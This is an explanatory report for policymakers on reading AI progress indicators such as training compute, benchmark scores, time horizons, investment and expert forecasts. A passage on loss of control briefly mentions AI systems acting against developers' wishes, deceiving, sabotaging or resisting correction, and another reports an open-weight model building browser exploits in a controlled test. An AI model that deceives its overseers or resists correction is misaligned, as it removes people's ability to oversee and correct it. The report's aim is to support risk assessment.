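# Interpreting AI progress indicators for policymakers

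## What an indicator records and what people infer from it

An AI progress indicator is a quantity that people track over time to judge how fast AI is advancing or what effects it is having. Examples are the computing power used to train a model, a model's score on a test, the money companies invest, and the number of reported accidents. Governments use such figures to assess strategic risk, meaning a risk large enough to concern a state as a whole: misuse of AI to cause mass casualties, loss of control over AI, or a sudden shift in military or economic power. No indicator measures strategic risk directly, so analysts have to infer it, and those who start from the same figure often give opposite advice.

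### Who collects the figures, and what they count

Much of the public data comes from a few organisations. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps databases of AI models, data centres, chip sales and AI companies, polls people on their use of AI, and runs its own tests. METR, an evaluation organisation, is best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) produces the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field that began in 2017. Some governments have their own testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers also publish data. Anthropic (2026), for example, asked its model Claude questions about anonymised transcripts of conversations to measure how complex people's tasks were and how often Claude succeeded at them.

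The indicators fall into four families: inputs, capabilities, use and incidents.

Inputs are what developers put into AI, mainly computation and money. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithms improve, so the same number of operations yields a better model each year. Analysts therefore also estimate effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer doubles training compute while algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that global corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130% in a year. If that growth were exponential, its doubling time (the time an indicator takes to double) would be about ten months.

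Researchers usually measure capabilities, or what models can do, with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare models. Lynch reports that success rates on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% by the 2026 edition of the AI Index. Over time, benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the top models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) partly avoids this problem by estimating a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that this works because benchmark scores rise and fall together, even across unrelated subjects. Why they do so is still an open question. A time horizon expresses capability as the length of task that a model completes with a stated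 success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates it from models' successes and failures on tasks of known length.

Figures on use cover adoption, revenue and the difference AI makes to its users. According to Lynch, generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, though only 28.3% in the United States. Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure unaided and 25 of 100 complete it with a chatbot's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Another effect of use, AI R&D acceleration, is how much faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps with the research. If progress that would take a year without AI's help takes eight months with it, the acceleration is 1.5.

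Incident counts record harm or near misses after the event, and they depend heavily on what the compiler treats as an incident. HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A separate OECD monitor recorded 435 reports in January 2026 alone. Either count can rise because AI does more harm, more people use it, or journalists pay more attention. The incidents chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* acknowledges "persistent gaps in measurement".

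### Five steps from data to action

Getting from a figure to a policy involves five steps of inference: observation, measurement, projection, risk judgement and decision. A single benchmark can illustrate all five.

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same brief. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

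An observation records only what happened. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 240 projects, so 41.3% means about 99 acceptable deliverables and 21% means about 50. Even records of the same result can differ slightly. In July, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gave 16.1% for an earlier model, Fable 5, and the Center's page now gives 15.8%. That difference is too small to justify changing anyone's view of AI, and people usually agree on observations once they have checked that they are looking at the same run.

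A model's score depends partly on the test conditions and the grader. The Center for AI Safety announced the 15.8% in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. For that evaluation, newer models had up to 24 hours per project, a second AI agent to criticise the first one's drafts, stronger supporting software, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Some of the rise since launch may therefore come from the set-up, and the Center has not yet worked out how much the extra spending improves results. When the Center tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the humans, though it still put the models in nearly the right order. That judge could help a buyer choose between two models, but it is too inaccurate for an economist estimating how much paid work AI can now do.

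People who accept the same measured score of 41.3% can still make different forecasts, depending on the curve they use. A straight line through the scores of October 2025 and November 2026 climbs about 3.1 points a month and reaches 90% early in 2028. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two scores, with the odds of success growing by a constant 31% or so each month, reaches 90% in late summer 2027, about six months sooner. Someone else may expect scores to stall well below 90% because some kinds of project resist automation. As of July, the Center listed transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game among the things that models could not do, though skilled people do them quickly.

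Suppose they agree on 90% by the end of 2027. They can still disagree about the risk judgement, which is the step from what AI will be able to do to the harm that may follow. According to Scale, the projects have a median length of around 11.5 hours of professional work and a median value of $200, and each comes with a clear brief. One analyst will say that few salaried jobs look like that. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports this view. In November 2026 it tested six models on actual work tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for employees, even though two of them top the ECI. A colleague will answer that the Remote Labor Index stood at 2.5% thirteen months ago, and that a model which fails Epoch's standard today may pass it next year. They disagree about how success at self-contained projects relates to holding a job, and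 to an upheaval large enough to trouble a state, and further scores from the same benchmark will do little to resolve this.

The last step is deciding what to do, and people who hold the same belief about a risk can be right to act differently. Suppose two officials both put the chance of a sudden collapse in remote employment within three years at 20%. One is responsible for a retraining scheme that takes two years to build, and has reason to start now. The other can raise unemployment benefits within weeks and loses little by waiting. People with different beliefs can also support the same decision. Two advisers may both recommend an inquiry, one because they are alarmed and the other because they want to show that the alarm is baseless, but their agreement will end when the inquiry reports.

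Two terms help identify where people disagree. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. For the analyst who doubts that commissions resemble jobs, a crux might be whether any model can meet Epoch's employee standard. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a model meets the standard next spring, and this result had a 60% chance if high benchmark scores soon carry over to whole jobs and a 20% chance if they do not. The ratio is 3, so someone who had considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the first a probability of 75%.

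### Why better data leaves disputes open

Three of the AI Index's creators discussed the hope for more and better figures in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020). Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, compared the field to a car industry that had never standardised horsepower, so every firm advertised its engines in its own unit. Common units would help with that problem, but Ray Perrault of SRI International pointed to a harder one: people who want more government funding have reason to present numbers that suggest underinvestment, while others pick numbers that make the funding look ample.

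The 2026 edition of the Index contains figures that support opposing arguments about public spending on AI. Lynch reports that private investment in AI in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23.1 times China's $12.4 billion, and that the best American model led by just 2.7% as of March 2026. An American lobbyist who wants a larger public programme can accurately quote the 2.7% lead, and an opponent can just as accurately quote the investment gap. Private investment probably understates Chinese spending, because state-run guidance funds also put an estimated $912 billion into various industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. Better data collection would improve the investment figure, but even a perfect count would not settle whether money or model performance is the better guide to national advantage.

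Intelligence services have long distinguished between collection, which is gathering information, and analysis, which is working out what it means. American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, described the problem as one of signals and noise: the clues that pointed to the attack lay among many more that pointed elsewhere, and stood out only afterwards. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo drew on three decades as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense to conclude that most warning failures came from misperception and faulty analysis, with inadequate collection a lesser cause. Poor analysis can also lead to poor collection. Grabo argued that American reconnaissance aircraft could have found the Japanese fleet, but nobody had assessed the threat in a way that would have sent them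 out to search.

Some experiments support this. *Do You Really Need More Information?*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) by the CIA's Richards Heuer, describes a study by the psychologist Paul Slovic. Eight experienced horse-race handicappers ranked the runners in 40 past races using the 5 items of information they considered most useful, then did so again with 10, 20 and 40 items. Their average accuracy stayed the same, with three getting worse and two improving. Their confidence rose at every stage, so they were well calibrated with 5 items but overconfident with 40. The sample was small, but the chapter cites a similar result from 32 clinical psychologists, who became much more confident but barely more accurate as they read more of a case file.

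Heuer allowed that more information sometimes improves a judgement. The chapter separates two kinds of analysis. In data-driven analysis, such as rating the combat readiness of a division, people agree on the method, and the quality of the answer depends on the quality of the data. In conceptually driven analysis, people have no agreed method, and the answer depends at least as much on the analyst's assumptions about how the world works as on the data. Counting the chips in a data centre is close to the first kind, while judging whether a 41.3% score is an early sign of mass unemployment is the second. For questions of the second kind, Heuer preferred the approach of a doctor, who forms several hypotheses about an illness and then orders tests that would distinguish between them.

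The comparison with Pearl Harbor is limited because AI analysts often lack basic facts. According to Lynch, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year, and the most capable models often come with the least disclosure. Better data collection could settle many disputes at the steps of observation and measurement, including how much of the Remote Labor Index's rise came from bigger budgets. It would help less at the later steps, where most of the arguments about danger take place.

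### Who reads these judgements

The readers are mostly people who did not gather the data and cannot check it: ministers, legislators, regulators, defence planners and the officials who brief them. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* lists what such readers need from a test result. They need to know exactly what the testers did, to which version of a model and with what tools. They need context, including what has changed since earlier models and whether the test measures what it claims to cover. They also need a result they can act on, because information that changes nobody's behaviour formally has no value. Manheim considers current practice poor at providing the information and context, and slowly improving at producing results that readers can act on.

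Work on intelligence warning adds that a warning must be timely and trusted. Grabo distinguished tactical warning, which arrives when an attack is under way or too close to stop, from strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures. Only strategic warning is much use to a policymaker. Grabo also held that a warning has failed if the analyst never conveys it. Decision-makers must know that they have been warned and trust the people warning them enough to act. Proctor's (2024) monograph on the theory of warning likewise treats warning as communication meant to prompt and enable an informed response.

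Intelligence agencies attach confidence levels to their assessments to avoid suggesting false precision, but according to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, readers elsewhere in national security often do not know how moderate confidence differs from high confidence. An official who reads that analysts have "moderate confidence" in rapid automation may take this as a reason either to prepare or to wait. One remedy is to set a trigger in advance, which is an indicator level that requires a specified action or review. For example, a labour ministry might commit to publishing an employment assessment within 60 days of any model scoring above 60% on the Remote Labor Index, as graded by human evaluators.

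## Fixing the question before reading the data

A labour ministry has to know what it fears before it can choose an index, such as the Remote Labor Index, or a threshold. An analyst's first task is therefore to write down the event, the date by which it might happen, and the decision that depends on the answer. In practice the decision comes first, because it limits which events and dates matter. A ministry deciding whether to build a secure laboratory that will take four years has little use for a forecast about next spring, or about an event the laboratory would not help prevent.

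Analysts who open the charts first tend to answer whichever question they can answer with those charts. Time horizons have good data and a striking trend, so analysts write about them, and a minister who asked about biological weapons receives a brief on software engineering. Writing the question first also guards against the habit Perrault described of choosing the number that supports the budget one wants.

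### How a vague target misleads

Officials often ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight related definitions. One requires AI to perform most economically valuable work at human level, another requires it to automate nearly all AI research, and a third requires a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. These events could happen decades apart.

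Experts can easily seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is predicting when a capable system will exist and the second when it will affect the economy. A committee that treats this as a fifteen-year disagreement about AI will look for evidence to settle a dispute that may not exist.

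False agreement is harder to notice, since nobody objects. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for policymakers by the European think tank CFG, collects definitions of "transformative" AI that range from a modest reorganisation of industries to a transition on the scale of the agricultural revolution. Microsoft has used $100 billion in profit as one threshold. Two advisers can agree that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 while one expects a very profitable software company and the other expects the end of most paid work, and they will discover the difference when the minister asks what to fund.

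### What the wording does to expert forecasts

AI forecasts can depend heavily on which milestone respondents are asked about, as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI shows. The research project AI Impacts has run the survey four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median year for a 50% chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

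That order is odd because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that beat people at every task could also fill every occupation, so full automation should become possible no later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the definition requires only that such machines could be built. It seems likelier that respondents picture different things when they read the two phrases, perhaps a list of test-like tasks in one case and a working surgeon or judge in the other. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers to both questions and found that the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. An official who quotes only 2047 is quoting the early end of a very wide range.

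The form of a question can change forecasts even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects within one definition can move estimates by ten to fifteen years. The median HLMI forecast in the AI Impacts survey moved 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 editions. That change is still informative because the survey kept its questions similar from one year to the next. The same difference between two surveys with different wording would not show that respondents had changed their minds, since the wording alone could account for it.

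AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", presents the 2024 edition of the survey. The answers also predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

A shared label is no guarantee of a shared target. Metaculus' *year of machine intelligence outperforming humans*, a question on a public forecasting platform, also uses the term HLMI but limits it to every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. The estimate there is April 2028. The 19 years between that and the survey's 2047 combine a different crowd, a later date of asking and one added adjective, and nobody can tell from the two numbers how much each contributes. Even Sarma and colleagues, whose subject is forecasting, use two definitions of HLMI. In one passage they attach the survey result to AI that does most professions as well as a typical human, a far lower bar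 than the one the respondents read. (They disclose that language models drafted most of their text, which they then checked.)

### Three stages, and the signals that track them

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages to keep such targets separate. Capability begins when the first system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment begins when people build that ability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

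The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so electricity's lag is a poor guide to AI's. Outsiders may also be unable to see the gap between capability and deployment. Many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected leading developers to keep their most capable models internal. If they do, tests of public models would record an ability some time after it first existed.

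Sarma and colleagues advise governments to tie security measures to the capability stage, since a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely used. Labour and education policy can wait for economic effects, which leave more time to adjust. Some frameworks add an earlier stage defined by training compute. Officials can observe compute more easily than ability, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can design a model to stay just under a legal limit.

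Most forecasting methods address the capability stage. Sarma and colleagues give the following reasons for relying on each kind of signal and for doubting it.

| Signal | Reasons to rely on it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of researchers | Respondents know the technology, and repeated questions reveal changes of mind | Answers shift with wording, and nobody has a track record on AGI |
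| Forecasting platforms and prediction markets | They react quickly and do well on precise, short-term questions | They need narrow criteria, which probably makes dates earlier, and thin markets are easy to manipulate |
| Models based on computing power | They use measurable quantities and state their assumptions | Modest changes to uncertain assumptions can move the date by decades |
| Extrapolated trends | They start from observed data, and several trends can check one another | They cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau, and developers may train towards the test |
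| Corporate investment | Companies are risking their own money | The biggest investors often make the boldest claims, and may spend for fear of falling behind |

They single out trends in computing power, capital investment and scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computation and data) as the forecast inputs predictive enough to inform action in the near term. They consider forecasting of AGI itself immature, partly because none of the predicted dates has arrived yet. They also gain some confidence from the shift to earlier dates across several independent methods. That agreement should count for less, because survey respondents, market traders and investors all follow the same model releases, so their forecasts can move together without each adding new evidence.

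### Which indicators bear on which risk

Uplift is the indicator closest to mass-casualty misuse, especially when measured in trials of novices doing laboratory or hacking tasks. The strength of a model's safeguards and the time freely downloadable models take to catch up with restricted ones also matter, because they determine who gets the uplift. Sarma and colleagues add that a new capability should be weighed by whether it changes an existing balance, such as that between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. A general score like the ECI is a weak guide here because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, particular capabilities can jump while overall performance rises steadily.

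To assess the risk of loss of control, an analyst needs to know what AI systems can do unsupervised, whether they would act against their developers' wishes, and how quickly they are improving. Time horizons are relevant to the first question, and tests for deception and sabotage are relevant to the second. The best candidate for the third is the share of AI research that AI does itself, which Sarma and colleagues regard as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners revisit their slower scenarios once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

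Whether that has already happened depends on what "substantially" means. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and cites Anthropic's estimate that more than 90% of its work is at or above the level called "AI collaborates". According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anthropic also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If "substantially" means more than half, Anthropic has passed that mark by the first measure but not by the second. A high share of automated research leaves less time to respond if the systems resist correction, but neither figure measures whether they would.

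The useful indicators of a shift in the balance between states are those that compare them: the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one, each country's share of advanced chips, and how much each country's armed forces use AI. World totals do not measure this shift, because global corporate investment could double again without either side gaining on the other. Sarma and colleagues do not cover comparisons between states, so their assessment of the signals offers less guidance on this risk than on the other two.

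Several popular figures track public attention and consumer demand rather than any of the three risks. CFG reports, for example, that Google searches for "AI" rose tenfold in five years, that mentions of AI in legislatures around the world went from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, and that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users. Sceptics also cite evidence unrelated to these risks, such as a chatbot's failure to count the r's in "strawberry". CFG argues that AI's strongest abilities matter more than its weakest ones, because people can choose to use it where it is strong. Raw incident counts are little more useful unless the analyst first picks out the cases that could have grown into one of the three risks.

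### Asking what a policy would change

Officials may not use even a precise forecast of the right risk. Sarma and colleagues find that decision makers have historically underused forecasts, in part because a forecast does not show how their decisions would affect the outcome. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether any available action would change that. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, which ask how the probability of Y would change if the government adopted policy X.

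Suppose a government is considering a rule that companies selling synthetic DNA must screen orders for dangerous sequences, and forecasters think it is equally likely to adopt the rule or drop it. One panel puts the chance of a serious AI-assisted biological attack within ten years at 4% with the rule and 16% without it. A second panel puts it at 9.5% with the rule and 10.5% without it. Both panels would report an overall probability of 10%, but only the first panel's estimates give the government a strong reason to adopt the rule.

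Conditional forecasts can make a protective rule look harmful. Governments often act because a danger has grown, so the rule's passage would itself be a sign of danger. A forecaster who reasons this way could give a higher probability of attack with the rule than without it, even while believing that screening prevents attacks. The analyst can avoid this by asking forecasters to compare two worlds that are identical up to the day of the decision. Their answers are harder to check, because the analyst will observe only one of the two worlds.

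Some well-known forecasts depend on a condition that readers tend to overlook. Grace and colleagues obtained the 2047 median on the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so an official cannot use it to work out what a deliberate pause in AI development would achieve.

### Rewriting "when will AGI arrive?"

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a good example of an answerable question. In spring 2026, the institute asked when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as METR measures them. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups were forecasting the same event, so the nine-year spread reflects a real difference of opinion,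 the kind that Sarma and colleagues trace to specific cruxes.

An analyst could replace the question about AGI with three of this type, one for each strategic risk:

- By the end of 2027, will a controlled trial find that a publicly available model raises novices' success at a laboratory procedure relevant to biological weapons by at least 20 percentage points? The answer would inform a decision on DNA screening.
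- By the end of June 2027, will any leading developer report that AI completes more than half of its research and development with only high-level human supervision? This would inform a decision on whether to inspect models before companies use them internally.
- At the end of 2028, how many months will the best Chinese model trail the best American one on the ECI if the United States keeps its present limits on chip exports, and how many if it lifts them in early 2027? This would inform a decision on the limits themselves.

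The new questions are much narrower than the old one, so each depends on specific data that may be missing. The answer to the first will be "no" if nobody runs the trial, however dangerous the models have become. The second relies on reports from companies that may prefer to avoid inspection and could stop publishing the figure. Each question therefore needs a rule, written at the start, that missing data leaves the question open and does not count as reassurance.

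## Reading figures on compute, spending and revenue

Whether limits on chip exports hold back Chinese models depends on how much computing power each side has and how well its developers use it. Figures on computing power can also give early warning of future models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so outsiders can often see the capacity for a model before the model exists, although it is harder to work out what that capacity will produce.

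### Estimating training compute

Developers often keep the training compute of their best models secret, so analysts have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that Epoch prefers to count the operations. A dense model uses all its parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) on every token, which is a word or part of a word. Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more. The total for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is therefore:

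training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the full parameter count would give an estimate 18 times too high.

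If a model's size is secret, analysts can estimate its training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, typically 30–50% in large runs. OpenAI reported that its ImageGPT model took about 2,500 chip-days. At 30% of a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second per chip, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

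Epoch AI gives each compute estimate a 90% range. The range extends by a factor of 3 either way for estimates labelled "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative", which is the label for GPT-4's estimate. A speculative estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ therefore has a 90% range of 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁷. Epoch sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores, and it warns against using those estimates to study how compute affects scores.

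The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. Until about September 2024 this made little difference, because developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new techniques then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training match the performance that previously took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks. Anyone ranking the two by compute, including a regulator applying a legal threshold, would probably have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

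Epoch AI expected this exception to be temporary, and so far that looks right. In December 2026, Our World in Data noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest compute estimate in Epoch's database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. About half of the 1,102 notable models in that database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models, so a chart of frontier compute can omit some of the most important ones.

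Training compute usually means the compute used in the final training run, excluding earlier experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Analysts have also not settled whether to count the compute behind a larger model that generates training data for a smaller one.

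The compute used to run a model is separate from the compute used to train it. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 405-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 500 tokens, and 20 times as many if it reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering. The longer attempt may solve a harder problem, though the model's training compute is the same. The world's capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than its raw computing power, by 4.6× in a year compared with 2.6×, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

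### Projecting effective compute

Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49× a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2×, close to the observed growth in compute. To project effective compute, analysts multiply the growth in training compute by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

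The efficiency gain is the least certain number in the calculation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Multiplying that best guess by 5× growth in training compute gives combined growth of 50× a year. The table shows how the combined figure changes with the efficiency estimate if compute growth stays at 5×.

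| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year | After three years | Time to grow 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end) | 10× | 1,000× | 36 months |
| 5× (half the best guess) | 25× | about 16,000× | 26 months |
| 10× (best guess) | 50× | 125,000× | 21 months |
| 20× (double the best guess) | 100× | 1,000,000× | 18 months |
| 50× (high end) | 250× | about 16,000,000× | 15 months |

Halving or doubling the efficiency estimate changes the three-year total eightfold but moves the date of a 1,000-fold gain by only three to five months. A planner who needs a date can therefore tolerate considerable disagreement about efficiency. A disagreement as wide as Ho's interval would matter more, because its two ends put the same milestone 21 months apart.

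Published estimates of efficiency vary partly because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that nearly agree: an Epoch estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months (2.8× a year), a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about 3× that researchers derived from falling prices. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher rate because it tracks how little compute developers need to match a performance level that an earlier model reached. Latecomers can train on the outputs of existing models, a technique called distillation, which saves compute without advancing the frontier. The catch-up rate is therefore a better guide to when others will match today's best model than to what the next frontier model will be able to do.

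Comparing two models can also give absurd estimates of efficiency gains. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate of improvement continued for a year, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

Multiplying the two growth rates assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. In an experiment Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some measured efficiency growth may therefore come from building bigger models, in which case a shortage of chips would reduce both growth rates. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this has little effect on AI companies'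 own measurements, because they probably re-measure every few months, before scale has changed much.

The 5× rate cannot last indefinitely either. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grows 5× a year, so the share of new capacity that such a run needs doubles every year. If it takes 3% of a year's new capacity today, it would take 96% five years from now, leaving almost nothing for users. This arithmetic is compatible with Epoch's expectation that its trends will continue through 2030, but a projection to 2035 would need a lower rate.

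### What falling costs mean for access

A capability that only a few companies can afford poses a different risk from one that anybody can buy. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI released a model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

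How fast costs fall depends on how new the capability is. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. This may help explain why earlier estimates differed so much. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* reported falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found 5-fold to 10-fold.

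Suppose a dangerous project needs $1 million of AI work today. If the cost of that work falls 13-fold a year, it will be about $77,000 next year, $5,900 the year after and $455 in three years. Even at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, it would be less than $10,000 in three years. High cost is therefore a temporary barrier, and officials should ask how long it will last.

These prices apply to customers a provider agrees to serve, and a provider can refuse requests or watch for misuse. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid those controls. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on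 six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

Training a model from scratch is also becoming cheaper. If efficiency improved 10× a year and chip performance per dollar improved 1.49×, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall 15-fold a year. Matching a $200 million training run would then cost under $1 million two years later, though a newcomer would still need the data and expertise.

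Falling benchmark costs probably overstate how quickly finished work gets cheaper. One reader of Roodman and Bye objected that real work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and that those costs should fall more slowly. The model's fee may be most of the cost of answering a simple question, but it could be a small part of the cost of a laboratory project.

### What investment and revenue can show

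By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion as of late October 2026 (The Next Web, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Spending on the build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

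One explanation is that executives at these companies know more than outsiders, because they can see unreleased models and order books. Sarma and colleagues describe capital investment as "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Sceptics see a bubble, in which investors pay high prices because they expect others to pay more, and AI companies use the money to sell their services below cost. Companies may also feel forced to spend because their rivals do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Epoch AI gives some support to this last view, arguing that competitive pressure led OpenAI to build GPT-5 on a smaller model rather than a larger one that would have taken longer.

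All these explanations predict enormous spending, so the $3 trillion total is only weak evidence for any one of them over the others. In the terms used earlier, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The price of renting chips is a more informative sign of whether AI spending is a bubble. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing power has historically fallen about 30% a year, but rose 30% over four months in early 2026. In a bubble, rents should fall much faster than usual as new data centres open without enough customers. Steady or rising rents would be evidence against a bubble. But AI companies are big renters and may be paying with investors' money, so an analyst should also check whether customers' payments cover the full cost of serving them.

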